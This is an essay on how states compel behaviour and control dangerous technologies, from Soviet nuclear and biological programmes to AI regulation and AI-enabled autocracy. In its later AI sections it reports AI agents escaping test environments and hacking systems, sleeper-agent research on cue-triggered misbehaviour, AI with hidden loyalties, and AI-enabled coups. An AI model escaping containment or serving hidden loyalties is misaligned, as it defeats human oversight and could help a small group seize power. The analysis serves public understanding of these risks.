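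The part of China's social credit system that affects individuals most is a court blacklist, which bars people from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets if they have not obeyed a judgment, usually to pay a debt. By the end of 2018, the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets, and they said that 3.5 million people and companies had paid what they owed because of the system. Some would have paid anyway, so the true effect is smaller. Courts can also blacklist critics. The journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case and found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket.

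Some Chinese towns experimented with scoring residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each resident at 1,000 points, deducted points for offences such as traffic violations, and added them for good deeds such as volunteering. In 2020 the central government told local authorities not to punish people without a legal basis, after several had stretched the idea to cover things like jaywalking.

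Democracies use some of the same methods. American states can suspend the driving licence of a parent who owes child support, and private credit scores affect who can rent a flat. The Chinese blacklist is more worrying mainly because people have less chance of challenging it in an independent court. It seems to work moderately well as a way of collecting debts. But the government's 2014 plan had the much larger aim of making Chinese society more honest, and there is no good evidence that it has done so.

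### When force works better than cooperation

Governments can enforce a ban most easily when people depend on someone the state controls. A debtor barred from buying plane tickets cannot fly, and a Chinese factory worker in 1985 could not hide a second child from the employer who also provided her housing. A ban works less well when people can find a substitute in private, such as an illegal abortion or a parent's gaming account. The substitute may be more dangerous than what the government banned.

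Compulsion works best for simple acts that officials can see, such as school attendance, which a teacher can record every morning. Agustina Paglayan (2021) found that in most countries the state had enrolled a majority of children in primary school before democracy arrived, often because rulers wanted obedient citizens. It is much harder to force people to do something well for years, such as bringing up a child they did not want. Force can also make people hide information the government needs. For example, people who expect to be taken to a quarantine centre have a reason not to report their symptoms.

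Persuasion is slower, but its effects can last because people have less reason to evade it. In 1965 about 42% of American adults smoked, and now about 11% do. American governments published the medical evidence, taxed tobacco, restricted advertising and stopped people from smoking indoors around others, but they never banned cigarettes. Nearly half of Chinese men still smoke. A dictatorship could use the same methods, but the Chinese state owns the monopoly that sells the country's cigarettes and depends on it for a large share of its revenue.

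## Whether governments can direct and restrain technology

Technology should be easier for governments to control than family size. Millions of people decide in private how many children to have, but only a few thousand may know how to design a reactor or train an AI model, and most of them work for an employer the state can pressure. However, getting engineers to build something new is a different task from getting them to stop or to contain something dangerous, and a government that does one of these well may do another badly.

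### The Soviet bomb and Soviet biology

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Each project had one goal and a test that nobody could fake. Stalin gave the bomb to Lavrenty Beria, his former secret police chief, who could take materials from any ministry and use prisoners to mine uranium. That priority helped the project avoid the shortages that held up ordinary factories, but a government cannot give every project priority. Spies also passed on the American design, which saved Soviet physicists from many false starts.

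The bomb project even protected physicists from the party. Early in 1949 ideologues were preparing a conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, but it never took place. In one account in David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Beria asked the project's scientific head whether physicists should abandon these theories, and he replied that they would then have to abandon the bomb.

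Biologists had no such defence. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on traits they had acquired from their surroundings. He promised better crops within a few years, much faster than ordinary breeding could. His best-known critic, Nikolai Vavilov, who had built one of the world's largest seed collections, died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his views. Stalin had edited the speech himself. Universities stopped teaching genetics and dismissed the people who taught it, and Lysenko kept much of his influence until Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

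A bad theory of farming can survive for decades because reported harvests also depend on the weather, the soil and the honesty of whoever reports them. Lysenko collected much of his evidence through questionnaires to collective farms, whose managers had strong reasons to report success. Meanwhile, American farmers were adopting hybrid maize, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. It went from less than a tenth of Iowa's maize to nearly all of it in under ten years. Lysenko's followers attacked inbreeding, and Soviet farms did not adopt hybrids widely until the mid-1950s.

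Democracies have backed bad biology too. More than 30 American states passed laws, based partly on crude ideas about heredity, under which doctors sterilised about 60,000 people. But geneticists could publish criticisms of those ideas and keep their jobs.

Most innovation, unlike building a bomb, requires many people to try different ideas because nobody knows in advance which will work. The economist János Kornai listed roughly a hundred major civilian innovations since 1917 and credited only one, synthetic rubber, to a socialist country. This is partly because the socialist countries were poorer than their rivals. China today is also authoritarian, but it leads the world in making batteries, solar panels and electric cars. It has hundreds of competing firms, and, as Gunitsky points out, even its most advanced AI models come from private companies such as DeepSeek. The Soviet weakness therefore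 seems to have come more from central planning and enforced doctrine than from the lack of elections.

### The Soviet internet that never was

Soviet scientists tried for decades to build a national computer network. In 1959, Anatoly Kitov, an army computing specialist, proposed that military computer centres process economic data in peacetime. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the army did not want to mix military and economic work. Kitov lost his position after he bypassed his superiors.

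Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kyiv, had a larger plan called OGAS, the All-State Automated System. It would have linked factories and planners across the country and used computer models to run the economy. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes how he took the plan to the Politburo on 1 October 1970, a year after the United States started ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were both absent. Yee's (2017) review, *How Not to Network a Nation*, says the meeting neither approved nor rejected the plan, and the party later supported only local systems. By 1989 OGAS had faded away.

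Benjamin Peters, who wrote the main history of OGAS, blames its failure on Soviet ministries that defended their own territory. In *Questions for Ben Peters*, he told Gershon that the first computer networks arose "thanks to cooperative capitalists, not competitive socialists". The ministries had good reason to resist, because a network that showed Moscow every factory's stocks would have exposed the spare supplies and hidden capacity that managers relied on to meet their targets.

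Scholars disagree about whether a better-connected Glushkov could have succeeded. Peters says in Hutchings's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that the failure was not inevitable. The historian Loren Graham (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, thinks it was, because ambitious people in a socialist system compete for influence through their institutions, and a planned economy needs those institutions to cooperate. Yee objects instead that OGAS failed because it required rebuilding the whole economy. ARPANET began by connecting four research sites and gave its graduate students almost no fixed goals. Yee's objection weakens the comparison considerably, since the two governments were attempting different tasks, and a Soviet network for a few universities would have threatened far fewer officials.

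### Which countries got the bomb

Nuclear weapons allow a fairer comparison because many governments have attempted the same thing. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), examined 17 dedicated weapons projects and counted the years from the decision to seek a bomb until the country had one or gave up:

| Project began | Succeeded (years taken) | Gave up (years spent) |
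|---|---|---|
| 1942–1964 | United States (3), Soviet Union (4), Britain (6), France (6), China (9), India (10), Israel (15) | None |
| 1970–2001 | South Africa (5), Pakistan (18), North Korea (29) | Syria (6), South Korea (8), Iraq (9), Brazil (12), Yugoslavia (13), Libya (33) |

The remaining project, Iran's, was 26 years old and unresolved. So projects became slower and less successful as the technology got older and better known. Hymans thinks management is the main reason. Engineers have to keep delicate machines running together for months, and they do this best when their leaders give them resources and let them organise their own work. He argues that where state institutions are weak, nothing stops a leader from interfering. In a 2012 interview with The Diplomat, he accepted that export controls and inspections had also had some effect in recent years.

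We cannot tell from these figures whether democracies build bombs faster than dictatorships. Stalin's project was the second fastest, and none of the ten countries that started after 1969 was a full democracy at the time, so there are no full democracies from that period to compare them with. Some governments also gave up their projects rather than failed. South Korea's dictator stopped under American pressure, and Brazil's elected government closed a project it had inherited from the military.

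Hymans's critics make a related point in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). Matthew Fuhrmann notes that Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China should have managed their scientists badly according to Hymans's theory, yet both succeeded quickly. Hymans replies that "institutions are not destiny". He credits General Nie Rongzhen, who shielded China's nuclear scientists from political campaigns, and says the project struggled whenever Mao's faction was strongest. This may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a critic can only find out afterwards whether a regime had someone like Nie.

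Iraq and Libya show in more detail how such projects go wrong. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied both in *Unclear Physics* (2016) and summarised her findings in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published by War on the Rocks. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein became more determined to get a weapon. In 1985 his scientists promised him a breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency, which turned out to be run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam then put Kamel in charge of them. Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did. He made some progress by buying equipment abroad.

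Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had a nuclear bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, which led to a war that ended the project. No colleague or parliament could have stopped him from making that mistake.

Libya never came close to building a nuclear weapon. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of the country's state institutions in the 1970s, and Libya had so few scientists that it could not dismiss those who did not turn up for work. Its scientists spent the 1980s trying to make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and produced none that worked. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of a Soviet-built research reactor. Yet Libyan officials at one point believed they were five years from a bomb, according to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

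Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that weak institutions hurt these projects, but disagree about how. Hymans emphasises a ruler who interferes too much. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, the scientists mostly ran the projects themselves, and the ruler could not tell whether they were making progress. Her explanation fits Iraq better before 1987. Gaurav Kampani points out in the same debate that Saddam left his scientists alone in that period and they still achieved little. Kampani adds that Iraq lacked trained people and heavy industry, and that it succeeded in making missiles and chemical weapons. Those were technically easier, and Saddam could see on the battlefield whether they worked.

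### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

A ruler can see whether a nuclear bomb works by testing it, but it is harder to tell whether a dangerous technology has been contained. Officials report that nothing has happened both when containment works and when they are hiding an accident.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. People who inhale anthrax need antibiotics quickly, but the army did not warn the city's doctors, who took more than a week to identify the disease. The authorities then vaccinated tens of thousands of residents but told them that contaminated meat was the cause, and the KGB seized hospital records. Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's party chief at the time of the leak, did not admit until 1992, when he was Russian president, that the military was responsible. In 1994 Matthew Meselson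 and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

The laboratory's weapons work violated the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet foreign governments learned its true size only after one of its directors defected in 1989. The leadership was therefore much better at keeping the programme secret than at containing the spores. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, after public criticism of chemical and biological weapons. That criticism had grown when nerve gas from an army test site in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep.

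Britain had its own laboratory accident the summer before Sverdlovsk. Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a university laboratory in Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. Britain had also failed at containment, even though the World Health Organization had already raised concerns about safety there. But health officials announced the outbreak, traced and vaccinated hundreds of people, and limited it to Parker and her mother, who survived. The government published a critical report, and laboratories around the world gave up their smallpox stocks until only two held any. British officials had a stronger reason to tell the public, since smallpox spreads from person to person and anthrax hardly ever does, and they had no banned weapons to hide.

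### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had a design flaw. In some conditions, inserting the control rods to stop the reaction briefly sped it up. Specialists had seen this effect during tests at another Soviet plant in 1983, but the operators on duty at Chernobyl did not know about it. Secrecy between Soviet institutions therefore helped cause the accident.

Officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. In the following weeks many children drank milk containing radioactive iodine. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children, and very few of these patients had died. The United Nations' radiation committee attributes a large share of the cancers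 to the milk.

Once the leadership accepted what had happened, it could mobilise people on a huge scale. It evacuated about 116,000 people that year, sent hundreds of thousands of workers to clean up, and enclosed the reactor in concrete and steel by November.

Democracies have also hidden information about nuclear accidents. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report on its causes, partly to protect nuclear cooperation with the United States. But within days of the fire, officials began destroying milk from an area that grew to about 500 square kilometres. In 2011 Japan's government failed to share its forecasts of where radiation from the Fukushima plant would blow, and some families fled into its path. The plant's owner had calculated three years earlier that a tsunami could overwhelm the site, and had not acted.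 But Japan restricted contaminated milk and vegetables within about ten days, and a commission appointed by its parliament published a report calling the accident man-made. Open government did not prevent either accident, but it probably helped keep contaminated milk away from children.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment as dangerous and unnecessary. A Chinese guideline from 2003 already forbade such work, but set no serious penalty. Investigators later said that He Jiankui had forged ethics documents and avoided supervision. The central government seems to have learned of the births when the public did, after an American magazine found his trial in an online registry. The party's main newspaper at first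 praised the work, then deleted its article.

China's government acted quickly once it learned that He Jiankui had edited human embryos. It stopped his research, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Implanting edited embryos became a crime in China in March 2021. But the government, which monitors its critics closely, had missed a prominent scientist breaking its rules in a hospital. Several American scientists had known of his plans and told no regulator, so he could have escaped notice in a democracy too. Britain has licensed embryo research since 1991 and inspects the clinics, which makes such work harder to hide. The United States relies more on a yearly ban in its budget law, which prevents regulators from considering applications for such work.

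Dictatorships sometimes restrain a harmful technology better than democracies do. East Germany's drug committee refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that harms babies in the womb. West Germany had weak drug laws and a company eager to sell it, and thousands of children there were born with damaged limbs. But the regulator in the United States, also a democracy, kept the drug off the market. In this case, having careful experts with the power to refuse a drug mattered more than having elections.

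### How China controls AI

China began to regulate AI products earlier than most countries. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They must describe how the algorithm works, assess its risks themselves, and update the entry when it changes. The first public list, that August, included algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that registration lets the state monitor the settings of AI systems as well as their results. But much of what the regulator learns comes from the companies, which know far more about their software than it does.

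Under Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register. A 2024 technical standard requires companies to check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

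Companies comply with the rules by filtering their training data, training models to refuse, and adding filters to the finished service. The rules delayed Baidu, which presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. They have also produced the political refusals that researchers find in Chinese models, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from building some of the world's best models.

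China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly govern what the public can see. They exempt companies and laboratories that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they give the regulator little authority over a powerful model that a company uses only internally. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses the danger of people losing control of AI, but it is not binding.

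### How democracies control AI

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on dangerous abilities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge these decisions in court. But under Article 2, the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

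That gap matters because tests can be dangerous. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These were containment failures by private firms in a democracy. The public knows about them because the firms disclosed them, so a lack of similar reports from other countries is weak evidence that agents there have stayed contained.

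The United States showed that a democracy can act much faster than the EU's procedures suggest. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter contained no detailed explanation of the danger, but officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

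No legislature had voted on this. Newsday notes that only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that made government vetting of new models voluntary. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on export law, including a 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the directive. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear.

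The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The government had shown that it could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. It is much less clear whether it was right to do so, since outsiders never saw the evidence. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, called the order an escalation of the company's conflict with the Trump administration, and a president could use a power this broad to punish a firm he disliked. Anthropic was still free to publish its objections the same day.

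| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tool | Registration and security assessment before public release | Duties on developers, with fines | Voluntary vetting, plus emergency export controls |
| Main concern | Political content and social stability | Serious risks from the most powerful models | National security |
| Can it withdraw a model? | Yes, with little chance of a successful appeal | Yes, subject to the courts | Yes, as in June 2026 |
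| Main gap | Models not offered to the public | Testing before release | No general law on AI safety |

Most other autocracies have less control than any of these three, because they rent advanced AI from abroad. Gunitsky gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and Oracle are to run a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. American officials could cut off the country's access to the models it depends on, as they did with foreign users in June.

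### Could a dictatorship pause AI more easily?

There is a fairly strong case that China could stop companies from training more powerful AI more easily than the United States could, if either government decided it had become too dangerous. Training an advanced model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, mostly in large data centres that officials can find. Few companies can afford it, and no Chinese company could safely defy the Communist Party. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. An American company ordered to stop could sue, lobby Congress, or wait for the next election.

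But the government first has to learn of the danger. An engineer whose AI agent has escaped would have to report it to a manager, who would have to tell officials who might be blamed for it. American companies also have reasons to keep quiet, but their employees can go to a journalist or a court with less fear of prison. Soviet reactor designers knew their control rods were flawed, but that knowledge did not reach the people who needed it, though the state could have ordered a repair at any time.

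The ruler also has to be willing to pause his own government's work. He might halt private companies but let a military laboratory carry on, as Soviet leaders did when they signed the treaty banning biological weapons and expanded Biopreparat, their secret biological weapons program. Democracies run secret military projects too, but reporters, legislators and rival parties make a large one harder to hide for decades. Other countries would also struggle to check whether the ruler had stopped the work, and if they suspected cheating, they would have less reason to pause their own.

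No government has yet stopped the training of advanced AI, so these conclusions are inferences from other technologies. A dictatorship that had decided on a pause could probably begin one sooner than a democracy that needed a new law. The June order suggests that this lead would be small in an emergency, at least where the democracy's executive already has the legal power to act.

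## Replacing officials, police and soldiers with AI

Governments may also use AI to replace the people they depend on. Even a dictator needs thousands of soldiers and police to obey him, and their refusal has ended regimes.

### When soldiers refuse to fire

On 11 March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, fired on crowds protesting against the war and bread shortages, killing dozens. The next morning, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment who had taken part in the shooting refused to go out again, killed their commander and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them. Tens of thousands had mutinied by evening, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated three days later.

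In May 1989 China's leaders ordered the army to clear protesters from Beijing. Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men in and went to prison. On the night of 3 June, troops from several parts of the country began shooting their way to Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people. Xu's refusal did not stop the crackdown because his soldiers obeyed his replacement and went in, and the leadership had other units to send.

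Soldiers watch what the others do, like the people in Kuran's crowds. A soldier who refuses an order alone may face a firing squad, but if his whole regiment refuses, there may be nobody left to punish him. This helps explain why mutinies are rare but can spread within hours.

Mass protest removes dictators fairly often. According to a *Foreign Affairs* article quoted in Kling's *1984 finally has arrived*, 44 authoritarian regimes fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated ten, and another 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. Some of those rulers might have kept power if their troops had been certain to fire on protesters.

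People can also gain rights when a ruler needs their cooperation. In *The perennial alignment problem*, Freestone cites Aristotle's observation that the ordinary men who rowed Athens' warships gained political power because the city could not defend itself without them. Freestone also cites the political scientist Michael Ross, who found that oil-producing states are 50% more likely to be autocracies. Oil income makes a ruler less dependent on taxpayers, and enough AI might reduce a ruler's dependence on the whole population.

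### How AI could make willing people unnecessary

In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe propaganda about the war in Ukraine. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier 2026) contrasts her protest with a 2024 remark by Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT. Simonyan said that a growing number of RT's presenters are not real people and that AI generates their faces and voices. AI-generated presenters cannot decide to protest on air.

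Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies the same reasoning to violence in an essay quoted in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*. Amodei writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An autocracy that used AI instead would not have those limits.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how replacing officials, police and soldiers with AI could let a few people, or even one, seize a country. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A head of state could press for military AI that obeys him even when his orders break the law, and competition with other countries might lead the armed forces to adopt it before anyone had built proper safeguards. Once he had taken power, a general strike might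 achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. He could also replace the people who had helped him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal by saving a model that had proved perfectly loyal and regularly replacing its AI workers with fresh copies of it.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry about AI with hidden loyalties, which would appear to serve the law but actually serve one person. They think the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk here, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and could pass the loyalty on without any employee knowing. There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can be hard to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, and found that ordinary safety training often failed to stop it. But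 responding to a cue is much simpler than working towards a coup for years.

A small group could also gain an advantage by having powerful AI before anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model and begin to pursue their own aims with it. Companies already restrict some models for good reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without expert help. Anthropic did not release it to the public (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026, *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*). Selected companies used it to repair their own software. This was meant for defence, but it gave a few organisations an ability that most governments lacked.

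Such a group might not need robot soldiers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research by political scientist Naunihal Singh, who treats a coup as a coordination problem in which units tend to obey whichever side they expect to win. A group that controlled an army's communications might therefore succeed by convincing each unit that the others had already joined it.

### What AI can do already

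Parts of this are routine and others are a long way off:

| Work | What AI can do now | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Match faces and sort through messages | Finding nearly every plotter with few false alarms |
| Office work | Draft documents and handle routine applications | Running a ministry without staff |
| Hacking | Find flaws and break into systems | Disabling a rival's armed forces |
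| Combat | Steer a drone to a target that an operator has picked | Holding a city without soldiers |
| Policing | Tell officers whom to look for | Arresting people and guarding prisons |

Surveillance is the most advanced of these uses of AI. The head of Russia's Investigative Committee, Alexander Bastrykin, said that the committee's software searches terabytes of video and has identified hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. He was boasting about his own agency, but existing software can easily do this task.

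Automation of physical work is much further behind. In Ukraine, some drones can follow a target for the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the link to the operator, but people still build, charge, transport and launch them. An army without soldiers would also need machines to do repairs and deliver ammunition.

Killing will probably be easier to automate than arresting. A small armed drone only needs to reach its target, while a robot police officer would have to climb stairs, pick out the right person in a crowded flat and bring him to a cell alive. A dictator who automated his forces early might therefore be able to massacre a crowd long before he could do without ordinary police.

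### Plans to automate government

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, has announced one of the most ambitious plans. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that AI agents would take on half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) reports that the agents are to make some decisions with minimal human intervention. The government will also assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI, which gives officials a reason to describe ordinary software as an agent.

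Most of what the UAE government had announced by early December was preparation. In September it introduced an AI adviser to the Cabinet. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes the adviser as a way to speed up decisions. In late November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 partners have joined the platform and that the government wants to train 80,000 federal employees and halve the time its operations take.

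A new decree-law then limited how federal bodies can use AI. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, reports that AI may analyse cases and make recommendations but may not exercise these bodies' discretionary powers. People must oversee its work, and anyone affected by a decision with legal consequences has a right to know if AI played a substantial part. On paper, officials will therefore keep the decisions they might refuse to make. But the Cabinet issued these limits and could relax them just as easily.

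Other governments have similar ambitions. Gunitsky reports that in 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials. In April 2026 the United States listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in its federal government, 70% more than in the last list under President Biden (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*). Many of these uses have nothing to do with coercion, and automating routine permits would not help anyone stage a coup. But an agency that has automated its records and correspondence needs fewer people to carry out an unlawful order, and fewer people would see it.

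### Depending on a few engineers

Gunitsky and Schneier think a dictator who automates his state will fall under the power of the engineers who build, repair and retrain the AI, because he cannot judge whether they are doing it honestly. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and later sold the throne to the highest bidder. The engineers would decide which threats the software flags and what the ruler sees on his screen.

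Gunitsky gives the example of June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow and Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler would rely on software to sort intercepted calls and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with his challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours, and he might never learn that the delay was deliberate. The engineers would still need someone with troops to take advantage of the delay, unless they also controlled the weapons.

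Russia has tried hard to keep its IT specialists. When they began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. When it called up reservists that autumn, it gave IT workers waivers. Gunitsky infers that a regime has to please the whole profession because it cannot know in advance which engineers it will need. But banks, railways and arms factories also need programmers, so these concessions are only weak evidence that surveillance systems give engineers power over the ruler.

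Even if the engineers have such power, ordinary citizens may not benefit from it. A ruler with $1 billion a year to spend on keeping people loyal could pay a million officials $1,000 each, or 100 engineers $10 million each. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that leaders who depend on a few people buy their support with private rewards, while leaders who depend on many have to provide things such as roads and schools, because paying each person separately would cost too much. A million officials also have relatives in every town who use the same clinics as everyone else, unlike a hundred rich engineers in a guarded compound.

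A small group also provides fewer chances for someone to leak an order or refuse it, which is how officials protect democracy in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* If each person who learns of a monstrous order has a 5% chance of exposing it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

| People who know | Chance that someone exposes the order |
|---|---|
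| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain |

By this calculation, a hundred engineers would still be hard to keep quiet. But a ruler can choose a hundred people carefully and have each watched day and night, which could greatly reduce the 5%. At 0.5%, the chance of exposure falls to 39%. Exposure also helps less if the ruler no longer needs anyone outside the group to obey.

Engineers are more of a danger to the ruler than a protection for citizens. In the same way, when the Praetorian Guard auctioned the throne in AD 193, it only replaced one emperor with another. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes a similar future, in which the most effective countries reorganise around fewer than a thousand powerful people in technology and thousands of skilled AI engineers, and keep everyone else under surveillance.

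### Could AI replace the engineers too?

Gunitsky expects AI systems to need human engineers for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks the systems will soon run themselves. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical about automation in general, and do not expect a government without humans in it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that large AI models are more like libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which rearrange relations between people, than like independent agents.

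Their description fits a chatbot better than the agents that now write and repair software and carry out long tasks on their own. A surveillance system will probably need fewer engineers, and judging by the table above, a fall from a hundred to ten would matter a lot. A ruler would still need to know whether the AI that replaced the engineers was working properly. He could ask a second AI to check the first, but two copies of the same model may share the same flaw or hidden loyalty.

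Dictators have long set up rival police forces to prevent coups, and buying AI from rival suppliers would help in the same way. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that this works only if no single coalition can disable every backup. Two AI systems from different companies don't meet that condition if they run in the same data centre. Democracies can take the same precaution, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent companies.

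### Renting AI from abroad

Because most autocracies rent their most advanced AI, many of the engineers they depend on will be foreigners. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the UAE's partners. The UAE wants at least 90% of its AI agents to run on secure government infrastructure, which should make it harder for a supplier to spy on them or switch them off. The UAE would still need new models and chips, and the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly the American government can cut off foreigners.

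Gunitsky notes that rulers have often trusted foreigners with their safety. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company owned by the American Erik Prince half a billion dollars to form a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Foreign soldiers have no relatives among the protesters and little chance of seizing power themselves. Foreign AI companies share these advantages, but they answer to their own governments, which a ruler cannot bribe as easily as a mercenary.

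This gives a few democracies some power over how other countries use AI, if they choose to exercise it. The June order was meant to protect American national security, not to protect people from their own governments. A ruler can also avoid this foreign control by running an open model on his own machines. Nobody abroad can withdraw a model he has already downloaded, though it may be less capable than the best ones he could rent.

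### Who makes the arrests?

Surveillance can identify people, but someone still has to arrest them. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's police, for example, detected far more women without headscarves than they could punish. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* similarly observes that people in China still protest despite living under more digital surveillance than anyone else, though they might protest more without it.

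Some punishments no longer require anyone to enforce them in person. A court can stop a debtor from boarding a train by adding his name to a database, and a bank can freeze an account without sending anyone to the customer's door. These penalties work well against people who have something to lose and want to go on living normally, but much less well against a crowd already in the street.

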